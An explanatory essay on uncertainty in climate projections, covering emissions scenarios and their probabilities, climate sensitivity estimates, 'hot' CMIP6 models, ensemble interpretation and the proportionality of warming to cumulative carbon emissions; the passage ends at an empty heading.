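Coquereau and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis of surface temperature in which interactions made up almost half of the variance. It treated the individual runs as a third factor, next to models and scenarios. The first run of one model has nothing in common with the first run of another, because the numbering is arbitrary. Averaging runs with the same number across models and scenarios cancels most of their fluctuations, so the analysis counts internal variability as interaction. The figure of almost half therefore probably does not contradict the 5%.

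### What research can narrow

Hawkins and Sutton asked how much climate research could reduce the uncertainty in projections. Research cannot reduce scenario uncertainty, which depends on what people choose to emit. It can reduce the uncertainty from internal variability for roughly the first decade, by starting the simulation from the observed state of the ocean, but after that the variability is down to chance. In a UK Met Office model, starting this way halved the error variance of global temperature forecasts for the next decade. Better observations and theory could reduce model uncertainty however far ahead the projection looks.

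Reducing one source of uncertainty narrows the range of projected temperatures by less than its share suggests, because the shares refer to variance and the range scales with the square root of variance. Hawkins and Sutton estimated that a 20% cut in internal variability would lower total uncertainty by 8–12% for the next decade in most regions. If the 8–12% refers to variance, the range would shrink by 4–6%. Removing a source that accounts for half of the variance would narrow the range by 29%.

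Even with perfect models, the expected change in rainfall over the next few decades would often be smaller than the remaining uncertainty, so an engineer who waits for better models before enlarging a reservoir will probably wait in vain. Model uncertainty grew between the fifth and sixth rounds of CMIP, so more research does not always narrow the range.

The split can also guide the choice of runs. A team with a small budget that studies rainfall in the 2030s should probably run several models many times under one scenario. A team that studies temperature in the 2090s needs several scenarios but can manage with few runs of each model.

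### What the shares depend on

Each share depends on which runs are included. If the modeller in the example had run only the high-emissions scenario, the scenario share would be zero and the models would account for all of the spread. Yip and colleagues therefore describe their scenario result as conditional on the choice of scenarios. The calculation also gives each scenario equal weight, as Wigley and Raper did, so adding an extreme scenario would raise the scenario share even without new evidence about emissions.

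A source's share of the total uncertainty can grow even when the source itself has not changed. Lehner, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *New potential to reduce uncertainty in regional climate projections*, gave less weight to high-emissions scenarios and used observations to narrow the models' range. This cut the total uncertainty about temperature in Central Europe in 2050 by about half. The share from scenarios fell from 46% to 39% and the share from models fell from 44% to 30%. The share from internal variability rose from 10% to 31%, although the weather had not become more variable.

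A source of uncertainty that nobody varies gets a share of zero, however important it is. Hawkins and Sutton left out carbon cycle feedbacks because their models took greenhouse gas concentrations as inputs. They also left out downscaling, the step from coarse global results to local figures. When researchers include several downscaling methods, the choice of method typically accounts for at least a quarter of the variance in local projections, averaged over the globe. For the same reason, a sensitivity analysis of a single AI timeline model gives structural uncertainty a share of zero.

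Models can also agree because they share a source of error. Landsberg and colleagues found that the variance between AI models was about a third of that between conventional models (0.73 against 2.18 °C²), and suggest that this is because the AI models all learned the seasonal cycle from the same reconstruction of past weather. When the researchers raised the sea surface temperature by 2 °C, beyond anything in the training data, the variance between the AI models nearly doubled, and one model simulated cooling over much of the land. The AI models' agreement was a poor guide to how well they would do in a warmer world. Hawkins and Sutton noted in 2009 that they measured the spread of the projections, not their errors, and that researchers had published very little on how the two are related for climate.

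## Emissions scenarios with and without probabilities

Hawkins and Sutton used emissions scenarios from the IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000), which deliberately gives no probability for any of them. Six modelling teams turned four storylines about the 21st century into the report's 40 scenarios. The storylines differ in whether the world becomes more global or more regional, and in whether people put economic growth or the environment first.

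The IPCC described all 40 scenarios as equally valid and gave none a probability. It warned readers not to build a central estimate from them, and not to treat the number of scenarios with similar emissions as a measure of likelihood. If 10 of the 40 reach about the same emissions in 2100, that may only be because the six teams chose to model similar futures. The IPCC also left out "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios as outliers, so the range depended on judgment too.

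### Should experts give the odds?

Stephen Schneider, who drew the "uncertainty explosion" in 1983, objected in 2001 to scenarios without probabilities. He argued that policymakers have to decide how much to spend on avoiding a danger, which depends on how likely the danger is as well as how bad it would be. If experts offer no probabilities, policymakers will inevitably assign their own and, as the IPCC (2007) summarised the argument, will do so without the established techniques for controlling well-known biases in human judgment. Expert probabilities are subjective too, but on this view they are better than policymakers' guesses.

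Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, replied that researchers should study all the possible outcomes instead of guessing the most likely one. Nebojsa Nakicenovic, a lead author of the scenarios, made the case at more length with the decision researcher Robert Lempert and others in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (2004). The paper begins with the usual way of using probabilities, which it calls "predict-then-act". Analysts first estimate the probability of each future, then rank the policies by their expected results. This works well for a contained problem with good data.

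They argue that climate change fails to meet the conditions in two ways. It involves many decision-makers with different aims, places and time spans, so there is no single choice to optimise. It also involves deep uncertainty, where the parties do not know or cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities of its inputs or the value of the outcomes. Experts' probabilities may then describe the world badly, and a government that relies on them may prepare for too narrow a set of futures. Officials will also tend to believe the experts whose probabilities suit their own values and priorities.

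Lempert and colleagues accept probabilities for many physical quantities, such as climate sensitivity, which researchers can estimate by comparing models with past temperatures. They are more doubtful about probabilities for population, technology and the economy, because these influence one another and may behave differently over time. The 21st century may differ from the 20th as much as the 20th did from the 19th.

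Both sides predicted that officials would misuse what they received. Schneider expected them to make up odds, and Lempert and colleagues expected them to choose the odds they liked. Both predictions could be right, and the later history of the scenarios supports at least Schneider's.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Unlike climate sensitivity, emissions can also change in response to a forecast. If a forecast of high emissions leads governments to cut them, the forecast will turn out wrong. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, consider this kind of behaviour largely unpredictable. They suggest combining scenarios with conditional probabilities, which would give the odds of each climate outcome if a particular scenario came about.

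How serious the problem is depends on who uses the forecast. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report from the US Climate Change Science Program, distinguishes people who adapt to climate change from those who decide how much to limit it. An engineer designing a harbour has almost no influence on global emissions and can treat other people's climate policies as one more uncertainty. If very high emissions would probably provoke strict policies within a few decades, the engineer may reasonably ignore the highest emissions paths.

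Governments negotiating a climate treaty cannot treat the probability of an emissions scenario as fixed, because their decisions can change it. Suppose experts give very high emissions a 5% chance because they expect strict policies. If the negotiators conclude from this estimate that strict policies are unnecessary, the estimate no longer holds. *Global-Change Scenarios* therefore recommends keeping extreme emissions scenarios in any analysis of how far to cut emissions. Experts could also avoid the problem by estimating the probability of very high emissions separately for each policy under discussion.

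### Separating the physics from the social story

With the 2000 scenarios, climate modellers waited for the emissions figures, and impact researchers waited for the climate runs. From 2005, researchers redesigned the process so that the groups could work in parallel.

Researchers first chose four Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs) from the published literature. *Scenarios* (2022), a chapter in a critical study of the IPCC, describes these as emissions scenarios that lead to specified levels of radiative forcing. They are named after their forcing in watts per square metre: RCP2.6, RCP4.5, RCP6 and RCP8.5. Climate modellers could start work on the RCPs immediately, while other teams wrote the five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), which leave out climate change and climate policy. Modellers then add policies to each SSP, usually a carbon price, until emissions fall enough to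 reach a chosen forcing.

The result is a grid with five social stories on one side and seven levels of forcing on the other. SSP5-8.5, for example, combines the fifth story, rapid growth based on fossil fuels, with a forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre. Some cells are empty because no model produced those combinations.

The grid of forcing levels and social conditions works because the climate responds to the gases in the air, whatever the reason for their release. An impact researcher can use one climate projection to study how the same warming would affect a rich, cooperative world and a poor, divided one. But a forcing level alone doesn't show whether it could happen. Judging that requires the assumptions about people, technology and fuel behind it. *Scenarios* notes that these assumptions are often left out when scenarios are passed on, even when the original publications set them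 out.

### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

RCP8.5 combined a large population, slow progress in energy technology, a great expansion of coal use and no climate policy. SSP5-8.5 later reached the same forcing in a richer world. Both were among many possible futures without climate policy, and the scenario experts insisted that none of these was more likely than the others.

Anyone who wants to show what climate policy would achieve needs a future without it for comparison, and people came to call RCP8.5, the highest of the four pathways, "business as usual", which sounds like a forecast. Similarly, the IPCC had advised using all six of its 1992 scenarios, but users often took a single one, IS92a, as their baseline. Even Schneider, in *The worst-case scenario* (2009), called the highest of the 2000 scenarios "business as usual".

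Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised the use of "business as usual" as a label for RCP8.5 in *Nature* in 2020. They argued that the scenario's assumptions, especially about coal, were outdated and implausible, and they wanted experts to assign probabilities to emissions scenarios. A study that treats RCP8.5 as business as usual, and calculates the benefit of climate policy as the difference between RCP8.5 and RCP2.6, exaggerates that benefit if emissions without new policies would be well below RCP8.5.

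Three researchers who study adaptation and decision-making replied that a single set of best-estimate probabilities could give decision-makers a false sense of certainty and lead to costly adjustments if the world developed differently than expected. They also published a longer version of their reply, *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis* (2020).

A very high pathway is also worth keeping because it helps researchers study tipping points and the limits of adaptation. With strong forcing, a few runs are enough to distinguish the response from internal variability, whereas scenarios with little warming need larger ensembles. And if warming made land and oceans absorb less carbon, lower emissions could in principle lead to the same high concentration, so the physical pathway could remain possible even if its assumptions about coal were wrong. These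 are good reasons to run RCP8.5 as a test of the climate system, but not to call it business as usual.

The episode supports Schneider's prediction. After scientists declined to rank the scenarios, many users ranked them anyway by treating the most extreme one as the default. Official probabilities might not have prevented this, since users had already ignored the advice to use the whole set.

### The 2026 scenarios

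In April 2026, Van Vuuren and colleagues published seven scenarios for the seventh round of CMIP, taking the criticism into account. They judge that the emissions of SSP5-8.5 have become implausible because renewable energy has become cheaper, governments have introduced climate policies and recent emissions have not followed that path. Many of the lowest paths from the previous round have also become inconsistent with emissions in the 2020s.

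| Scenario | Assumed course |
|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policy, and clean technology develops slowly |
| High-to-Low | Like High until mid-century, then deep cuts to net-zero carbon dioxide by 2100 |
| Medium | Policies in force in 2025 continue, with no new ones |
| Medium-to-Low | Stronger policies come late, with net-zero carbon dioxide around 2100 |
| Low | Governments roughly meet their pledges for 2030 and reach net-zero carbon dioxide around 2070 |
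| Low-to-Negative | Warming passes 1.5 °C by more than in Very Low, then very large carbon removal brings it down |
| Very Low | Governments cut emissions as fast as is plausible, and warming returns below 1.5 °C by 2100 |

By 2100, annual emissions across the scenarios range from well below zero to about a third above today's, and warming in a simple climate model ranges from about 1.5 to almost 3.5 °C. Even the High scenario requires much more coal, oil and gas than the known reserves worth extracting at current prices. It stays within estimates of total resources, so it depends on future prices and technology making more of the fuel worth extracting.

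Van Vuuren and colleagues say that High is not business as usual and that Medium is not the most likely outcome. As with the scenarios from 2000, they give no probabilities, but they no longer treat all the scenarios alike. They define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood, design High to be "as high as plausible" and Very Low to be "as low as plausible", and expect people to consider both less likely than the scenarios in between. These judgments about probability have no numbers attached, so a reader cannot tell whether "non-negligible" means one chance in ten or one in a thousand, and a harbour engineer would design differently for each.

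### The missing effect of damage on emissions

Because all seven scenarios assume that climate change has no impacts, a world that warms by more than 3 °C has the same economic growth as one with an unchanged climate. The judgment that High is plausible therefore depends on an assumption known to be false. Van Vuuren and colleagues give two reasons for making it. First, impact researchers will use the scenarios to calculate damage, and they would count some of it twice if the scenarios already included it. Second, integrated assessment models cover only some kinds of damage, so including those would give a partial and rather arbitrary result.

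Tebaldi, O'Neill and Byers (2026), in *Climate Impacts in Scenarios*, argue that researchers should now test how much this matters. They report concerns that the highest scenarios may be too high, because heavy damage could slow the economy and so reduce emissions. The lowest scenarios may be too low, because they rely partly on forests to remove carbon, and modellers usually include the extra growth that carbon dioxide gives plants but rarely the droughts and fires that kill trees. If both concerns are right, the true range of emissions is narrower than the published one.

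A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be at the high end. Suppose emissions would otherwise stay at 50 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide a year for 75 years, a total of 3,750. If climate damage shrinks the economy by a share that rises steadily from zero to 10% over that period, and emissions fall in proportion, the total would be 5% lower. That is about 190 gigatonnes, or five years of emissions at the 2026 rate. Larger damage would have a larger effect, but other responses could offset it. For example, people in a hotter world use more energy for cooling, and a poorer country may replace its old coal plants more slowly.

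Modellers have struggled to include the feedback for several reasons. In most integrated assessment models, economic growth is an input, so lost harvests or flooded factories cannot shrink the economy. Most models also work in steps of several years and for regions the size of a subcontinent, which is too coarse to capture a flood or heatwave. Some assume that decision-makers foresee the whole century, which works for planning power stations but makes sudden shocks hard to represent. Others have people respond only to past and present conditions, so nobody in the model prepares for damage that scientists already expect.

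Tebaldi and colleagues propose that several teams run the same experiment in stages. Each team would first add a common damage function, a formula that converts warming into economic loss, with a central version and upper and lower bounds, and apply it to the warming from its original run without damage. This is inconsistent, because damage that lowered emissions would also reduce warming, but it is an easy way to check whether emissions change noticeably. If they do, the teams would recalculate emissions, climate and damage together, step by step. Later experiments would add separate effects on water, crops, labour and energy demand.

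Early studies suggest that including damage functions changes emissions enough to affect the climate by more than internal variability does. But damage estimates vary so widely that Tebaldi and colleagues leave open whether the final ranges will be narrow enough to guide decisions. They would also keep the scenarios without damage for comparison.

### Probabilities to 2300

Economists who estimate the social cost of carbon generally need probabilities, because they calculate expected damages, an average over possible futures weighted by how likely each one is. They also have to look about 300 years ahead, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long. Resources for the Future (RFF), a research organisation in Washington, produced probabilistic projections to 2300 for this purpose, and US officials have since used them in their estimates.

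The projections combine statistical models with expert elicitation, a formal procedure for asking specialists to state their uncertainty in numbers. For population, the RFF researchers extended the statistical method that the United Nations uses for its official forecasts, which run to 2100. They then adjusted the method after nine demographers reviewed the preliminary results.

For income, the researchers used a statistical model in which a group of developed economies sets a global frontier and each country moves relative to it. The model produces thousands of possible growth paths. They then asked experts about long-run growth and reweighted the paths to reflect the answers. As a simplified example, if 20% of the paths had growth above some rate and the experts put the chance at 10%, each of those paths would count half as much, and each of the others slightly more.

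Future policies and technologies may have no precedent, so history is a poor guide to emissions over centuries, and the researchers relied on the experts instead. The experts gave ranges for carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry, for carbon removal, and for methane and nitrous oxide. They included their own uncertainty about future climate policy and estimated how emissions would change if the economy grew faster or slower. With these last estimates, a draw with rapid growth gets emissions suited to rapid growth, which avoids the mistake of treating correlated inputs as independent.

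| Quantity | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population in 2300 | 2.8 billion | 7.3 billion | 21 billion |
| Average growth in income per person, 2020–2300 | 0.17% a year | 0.88% a year | 2.7% a year |
| Net carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 | −7 gigatonnes | 17 gigatonnes | 62 gigatonnes |

After 280 years at these growth rates, the average person would be about 1.6, 12 or 1,700 times as rich as in 2020. A range this wide hardly conveys false certainty. The RFF researchers argue, in contrast, that the SSPs, which have no probabilities, and their usual extensions beyond 2100 cover too little of the uncertainty.

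Van Vuuren and colleagues accept that projections of this kind can provide valuable insights, but object that the methods involve choices and subjective judgments that the research community does not widely share. In the RFF projections, these include which experts to ask, how to combine their answers and how far to let them overrule a statistical model. A different panel might have given quite different odds for emissions in 2100, and there is no record of past forecasts over such a long period to show which panel to trust.

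The objection is fair, but it also applies to the 2026 scenarios. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that plausibility is a subjective judgment and that futures outside their range are possible. RFF's judgments, however, include probabilities that others can check and dispute. RFF's 95th percentile for 2100 is almost 50% above the emissions of its starting years, whereas the High scenario ends about a third above today's. RFF's experts therefore gave more than a 5% chance to emissions higher than Van Vuuren and colleagues consider plausible. They also gave less than a 5% chance to emissions as low as those in the lowest of the new scenarios. Part of the gap may exist because RFF consulted its experts several years earlier, before much of the evidence that led Van Vuuren and colleagues to lower the top of their range.

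## Climate sensitivity and ensembles of climate models

Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, is a property of the planet and, unlike emissions, doesn't depend on choices people have yet to make. Climate scientists still took about 40 years to narrow the range of estimates, partly for mathematical reasons.

### Feedbacks and the long upper tail

If a doubling of carbon dioxide changed nothing except the temperature, the Earth would warm by about 1.2 °C. But warming has side effects that cause more warming. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, and melting ice uncovers darker ground that absorbs more sunlight. The feedback factor f is the extra warming that each degree of warming produces in this way. If f is 0.5, the first 1.2 °C leads to another 0.6 °C, which leads to another 0.3 °C, and so on. The sum is 2.4 °C, and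 in general

warming = 1.2 °C ÷ (1 − f)

*Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* (Roe and Baker, 2007) uses this formula to explain why estimates of sensitivity have a long tail of high values. Raising f from 0.50 to 0.65 increases the warming from 2.4 to 3.4 °C, but raising it by the same amount again, to 0.80, increases the warming to 6.0 °C. A symmetric range of error in f therefore produces a range of warming that extends further above the central estimate than below it.

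If f follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13, which is typical of climate models, the central 95% of the curve runs from about 0.40 to 0.90, which corresponds to warming of 2.0 °C to more than 12 °C. A small part of the curve lies above f = 1, where the warming would never stop, and Roe and Baker call such values unphysical. They found that the same formula closely fitted several published distributions of sensitivity obtained by very different methods.

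Clouds cause most of the uncertainty in f. In one group of models cited by Roe and Baker, water vapour and the related change in temperature with height add 0.31 to f, with a standard deviation of 0.04, while clouds add 0.22, with a standard deviation of 0.12.

Roe and Baker concluded that better knowledge of the feedbacks would do little to narrow the range of sensitivity, and they expected the next IPCC report to give much the same range as the 2007 report. Hannart and colleagues (2009) objected that, under Roe and Baker's own assumptions, a smaller spread in f reduces the uncertainty about sensitivity almost in proportion.

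The disagreement depends largely on which measure of uncertainty one uses. With a mean feedback factor f of 0.65, halving the standard deviation from 0.20 to 0.10 leaves the chance of a sensitivity between 4.5 and 8 °C at about 18%. But the chance of more than 8 °C falls from 16% to 2%, and the central 68% range shrinks from 2.2–8.0 °C to 2.7–4.8 °C. Research on feedbacks is therefore more useful than Roe and Baker's conclusion suggests, especially to someone worried about the worst outcomes.

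The reinvestment loop in Epoch AI's GATE model can amplify errors in the same way. If each round of reinvestment yields nearly as much as the round before, a small error in the loop's strength causes a large error in the forecast.

### Does the tail come from the prior?

A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, the probability given to each value before looking at the evidence. It then multiplies the prior by the likelihood, a measure of how well each value would account for the evidence. Roe and Baker acknowledged that their curve results from a prior that treats all values of f as equally likely. Critics of such curves object that their shape partly reflects this choice.

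Treating all values of f as equally likely makes small amounts of warming more likely than large ones. Warming of 2 to 3 °C corresponds to f between 0.40 and 0.60, but 6 to 7 °C corresponds only to f between 0.80 and 0.83. This prior makes 2 to 3 °C seven times as likely as 6 to 7 °C before any evidence comes in. Some researchers have argued that a person who knows nothing about sensitivity should give equal probability to each degree of warming instead.

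The prior does affect the length of the tail, as the objection says, but the proposed alternative makes the tail longer. A symmetric curve would need a prior or evidence that counts even more strongly against high sensitivity. After several critics questioned the skewed shape, Roe and Armour (2011) returned to the assumptions behind it and again described the estimates from both observations and simulations as highly skewed.

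### From 1979 to 2021

In 1979, a committee led by the American meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that climate sensitivity was between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, without saying how likely it was to lie in that range. In 2013, the IPCC gave the same range, with a probability of at least 66% that sensitivity lay within it. Roe and Baker had correctly predicted that the range would change little from the IPCC's previous report.

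The range narrowed soon afterwards. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) gave a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C for "effective" sensitivity, which is extrapolated from the first 150 years after a sudden increase in carbon dioxide. Its 66% range for the traditional measure, the warming once the climate has settled, is 2.6 to 4.1 °C. *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, 2021), a chapter of the IPCC's science report, gave a best estimate of 3 °C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C, half as wide as the 1979 range. *The Sixth Assessment Report of the IPCC* (Somerville, 2025) cites the same best estimate.

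Estimates of climate sensitivity have improved mostly at the low end. Forster and colleagues are virtually certain that sensitivity exceeds 1.5 °C, the bottom of the old range, but they have only medium confidence in 5 °C as the upper end of their 90% range.

### Three lines of evidence

Sherwood and colleagues combined three kinds of evidence. The first is the study of individual feedbacks, using satellite observations and detailed simulations of clouds. Adding up six feedbacks, they found that each degree of warming makes the Earth lose about 1.3 more watts of heat per square metre, with a standard deviation of 0.44. A doubling of carbon dioxide adds about 4.0 watts per square metre, so the Earth must warm by 4.0 ÷ 1.3, or 3.1 °C, to restore the balance. Changing the 1.3 by one standard deviation either way gives 2.3 and 4.7 °C, so this calculation has the same long upper tail.

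The second line of evidence is the warming since the 19th century. It is strong evidence against a low sensitivity, because a very insensitive climate would not have warmed so much. It is weak evidence against a high sensitivity, because aerosols have offset an uncertain part of the greenhouse gas forcing, and because the oceans have warmed in an uneven pattern that affects clouds and has probably held back warming so far. If this pattern fades, future warming will be greater than the past record would lead us to expect.

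The third is the climate of the distant past. During the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, the world was 3 to 7 °C colder than just before industrialization, and ice cores record how much carbon dioxide the air contained. About 3 million years ago, it was 1 to 5 °C warmer. The ice age gives the strongest evidence against a very high sensitivity, which would have made the world colder than it was.

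To combine the evidence, Sherwood and colleagues in effect multiplied the probabilities from the feedback studies by the likelihoods from the other two sources. In their example, if one piece of evidence shows that sensitivity is above 3 °C and another shows that it is between 0 and 4 °C, it must be between 3 and 4 °C, a narrower range than either gives alone.

Multiplying the likelihoods from different lines of evidence is valid only if their errors are independent. Sherwood and colleagues give the example of measuring water temperature with a thermometer that has a standard error of 2 °C. A second reading from an equally accurate instrument of a different kind reduces the error to 1.4 °C, but a second reading from the same thermometer adds nothing because it repeats the same error. The researchers left out evidence from a hot period 56 million years ago partly because its temperature and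 carbon dioxide estimates probably share errors with those from 3 million years ago.

They found one important error that feedback studies and the historical record might share. Both calculations assume that the uneven pattern of ocean warming is temporary. If it is partly a lasting response to carbon dioxide, both overestimate sensitivity. Allowing for a shared error widened the 90% range from these two sources only slightly, from 2.2–6.9 °C to 2.1–7.4 °C, because most errors in each source don't affect the other.

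Sherwood and colleagues also repeated the calculation without each line of evidence and with different priors.

| Calculation | 66% range (°C) | 90% range (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| All evidence, equal prior for feedbacks | 2.6–3.9 | 2.3–4.7 |
| All evidence, equal prior for sensitivity | 2.8–4.5 | 2.4–5.7 |
| No feedback studies, equal prior for feedbacks | 2.4–4.1 | 2.0–5.2 |
| No feedback studies, equal prior for sensitivity | 2.8–5.2 | 2.3–6.9 |
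| No historical record, equal prior for feedbacks | 2.3–3.7 | 2.0–4.6 |
| No past climates, equal prior for feedbacks | 2.6–4.6 | 2.2–6.4 |

Leaving out the historical record lowers the bottom of the estimated range for climate sensitivity, and leaving out evidence from past climates raises the top to 6.4 °C. The prior matters more when there is less evidence. Changing it moves the top of the 90% range by 1.0 °C with all the evidence and by 1.7 °C without the feedback studies.

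Sherwood and colleagues prefer a prior that makes all feedback values equally likely. To make all sensitivities equally likely instead, they would have to assume that the feedbacks tend to offset one another, so that a new measurement of the ice feedback would change their estimate of the cloud feedback. They know of no evidence for such a link.

### Models that share code

None of these calculations takes its range directly from the sensitivities of climate models. That turned out to be wise, because the models' range widened from 2.1–4.7 °C in CMIP5 to 1.8–5.6 °C in CMIP6, while the range implied by other evidence narrowed.

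A set of climate models is not a random sample. Centres join CMIP because they have a model to contribute, and nobody picks the models to cover the full range of possibilities. Many models share code or whole components, such as the ocean model. Modellers also know how much the world has warmed and which sensitivities their colleagues consider reasonable, and Sherwood and colleagues acknowledge that modellers may have rejected models that did not fit.

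Suppose ten models each estimate sensitivity with a typical error of 1 °C. If the errors are independent, the average of the ten has a typical error of about 0.3 °C. If the models share some of their errors, so that the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.5, the average has a typical error of about 0.7 °C, slightly worse than the average of two independent models. Adding 90 more models of the same kind would barely reduce this error. The models would also typically differ from their average by only about 0.7 °C, which would make their estimates look more accurate than they are.

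For a long time, the IPCC and most researchers treated every model as equally good and independent, which climate scientists call "model democracy". Brunner and colleagues (2020) instead gave more weight to sixth-round models that reproduced the past climate well and less to those that resembled other models. If two models were exact copies, a scheme of this kind could give each half the weight it would otherwise get.

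### The hot models

Model democracy had worked fairly well because the models' range of sensitivity roughly matched the other evidence, but the range in the sixth round did not. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022) reports that 18% of the new models had a sensitivity above 5 °C, and 27% were more sensitive than any model in the previous round. The IPCC's 90% range ends at 5 °C, which leaves a chance of about 5% above it. Counting models would therefore have put the chance of a sensitivity above 5 °C at more than three times the IPCC's estimate.

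Forster and colleagues trace the high sensitivities in some models to changes in clouds outside the tropics, which arose when modellers tried to match satellite observations more closely. But the closer match did not improve the models in every respect, and some of the high-sensitivity models did worse at reproducing recent warming and the climates of the distant past.

The IPCC therefore did not use the raw average for its main projections of global temperature. It first averaged the results of three studies that had narrowed the models' range by comparing their simulations with observed warming. It then ran an emulator with the IPCC's own estimates of sensitivity, and averaged the two sets of projections with equal weight, according to *The Role of Climate Model Emulators in IPCC AR6*.

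An emulator can be little more than a heat budget. Suppose doubled carbon dioxide adds 4.0 watts per square metre and the Earth loses 1.3 more watts per square metre for each degree of warming. After 1 °C of warming, a surplus of 2.7 watts remains and heats the ocean and the air. The emulator calculates the resulting rise in temperature, updates the budget and moves on to the next year, until the surplus reaches zero at 3.1 °C. Since a run takes almost no time, a researcher can repeat it with thousands of values for sensitivity and for how quickly the ocean absorbs heat.

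*Increased Importance of Earth System Model Emulators in the IPCCs Sixth Assessment* describes how researchers can tune emulators to assessed ranges for quantities such as climate sensitivity, then check them against observed temperatures and ocean heat. For example, researchers tried 3,000 sets of parameters in one version of the emulator FaIR and kept the 501 that best matched global temperatures from 1850 to 2014.

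The IPCC projects 0.2 to 0.7 °C less warming by 2100 than the raw average of the models, depending on the scenario. That is 15 to 29% less warming, measured from 2015–2020.

This solved the problem only for global figures. A researcher who needs daily rainfall in Kenya cannot get it from the IPCC's combined temperature projections and has to go back to the complex models, including the hot ones. In the Carbon Brief article, climate scientists warned that many studies were already giving the hot models too much weight, and offered two remedies.

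One way to screen an ensemble is to drop models whose transient climate response is outside the IPCC's likely range of 1.4 to 2.2 °C. The transient climate response is the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year. This screen removes about 40% of the models, and the rest closely reproduce the IPCC's global projections. Screening by climate sensitivity instead would remove 60%.

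The other remedy is to study a given level of warming. For a world that is 2 °C warmer, a researcher takes each model's results from the years when that model reaches 2 °C, whether that is 2040 or 2070. The researcher can then use every model, because a model's sensitivity affects only when it reaches 2 °C. The researcher must estimate the date separately, and the results may be less reliable for effects that depend on how fast the world warms or where the aerosols are.

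Both remedies have a drawback, because a model can be too sensitive and still simulate a region's rainfall well. For example, projections of drought in the North American southwest differ widely, but the differences have little to do with sensitivity. Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models*, opposed giving these models less weight in impact studies. The Carbon Brief article also recommends keeping them for research on unlikely but very harmful outcomes, since nobody can yet rule out a sensitivity above 5 °C. The disagreement over weighting is mainly about what an impact study is for. A study that estimates expected losses will overestimate them if a fifth of its models are too hot, but a study that tests whether a city could survive the worst plausible case needs those models.

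### Can an ensemble give probabilities?

Climate scientists often treat the spread of an ensemble as a probability distribution. If the models' results follow a bell curve around 3 °C, scientists use the curve to judge how likely each value is. Many philosophers of science, including Gregor Betz, Wendy Parker, Joel Katzav and Eric Winsberg, have criticised this practice. Their main objection is that the models are not independent draws from the possibilities, so statistics designed for random samples do not apply. Ensembles are also likely to leave out extreme outcomes, because modellers build on one another's successes and reject results far from observations.

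The critics propose more modest interpretations of the ensembles. Some would report only the range of the models' results, without assigning probabilities within it. Betz and Katzav would treat each model's result as a real possibility and infer nothing from how many models agree on it.

Dethier, in the draft paper *Ensembles as Evidence, Not Experts*, defends using probabilities, at least as a step in scientific reasoning. A single model that gives 2.5 °C provides no information about how far off it might be, but ten models that give results between 2 and 4 °C provide some, even if imperfect. A researcher who ignores that information throws away evidence. Dethier argues that scientists should interpret the ensemble's distribution as they would a reading from an instrument with known faults, and does not claim that it is the right answer.

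Dethier's best example is the calculation of how much of the observed warming is due to greenhouse gases. These gases warm the surface and cool the upper atmosphere. Researchers use climate models to estimate this pattern, or "fingerprint", and look for it in observations. If they treat one model's fingerprint, or the average of several, as exact, its errors carry through to the answer. Dethier compares this to rounding in the middle of a calculation. In tests on data where the true answer was known, methods that accounted for the differences between models were more accurate and reliable.

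Dethier also argues that missing extremes are a bigger problem for the critics' own proposals. Even if ten models were a perfect random sample, there would be only a 40% chance that at least one of them represented an extreme with a 5% probability. A researcher who lists only the models' results will probably miss that extreme, whereas one who fits a distribution can estimate how likely it is. The estimate may be wrong, but the researcher at least knows that outcomes outside the models' results are possible.

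This reply is convincing for calculations like the fingerprint one, where the distribution is an input and researchers can test the final result. It is weaker for probabilities given to the public, which Dethier sets aside. It also depends on whether scientists can correct the known faults of their ensembles, which Dethier regards as an unsettled empirical question.

With the hot models, the ensemble exaggerated the upper extreme instead of leaving it out, so a standard correction that widened the range would have made the error worse. The IPCC could correct the projections because it had a century and a half of temperature records and independent estimates of sensitivity. There is much less evidence to check the models against for summer rainfall in a single region late this century, so the critics' warning applies more strongly there.

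## Why warming is nearly proportional to cumulative carbon emissions

Climate sensitivity relates warming to the concentration of carbon dioxide, which people influence mainly through their emissions. A forecaster who starts from emissions must estimate how much of the gas stays in the air and how long the ocean delays the warming, and each estimate adds error. In 2009, climate scientists found that for many purposes they could skip these estimates.

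Allen, Frame and colleagues (2009), in *Warming caused by cumulative carbon emissions towards the trillionth tonne*, ran simple models of the climate and carbon cycle under many emissions paths, using observations and more complex models to constrain the results. They found that peak warming from carbon dioxide depended on the total amount emitted and hardly at all on the timing or peak rate of emissions. It was also less uncertain than the eventual warming at a fixed concentration, which depends on climate sensitivity and its long upper tail. The title refers to a trillion tonnes of carbon, equivalent to 3,670 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide. People had emitted about half of that by 2009 and roughly 72% by the end of 2025.

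Matthews, Gillett and colleagues (2009), in *The proportionality of global warming to cumulative carbon emissions*, drew on three results from earlier model experiments. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes about the same warming whatever the concentration already in the air. The total emissions compatible with a stable climate do not depend on their timing. The warming from a single pulse stays roughly constant for decades to centuries. If every tonne adds the same lasting amount of warming, total warming is the number of tonnes times that amount. The full warming takes about 10 years to appear after a pulse of 370 gigatonnes, and longer after a larger one.

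### The ratio and its two factors

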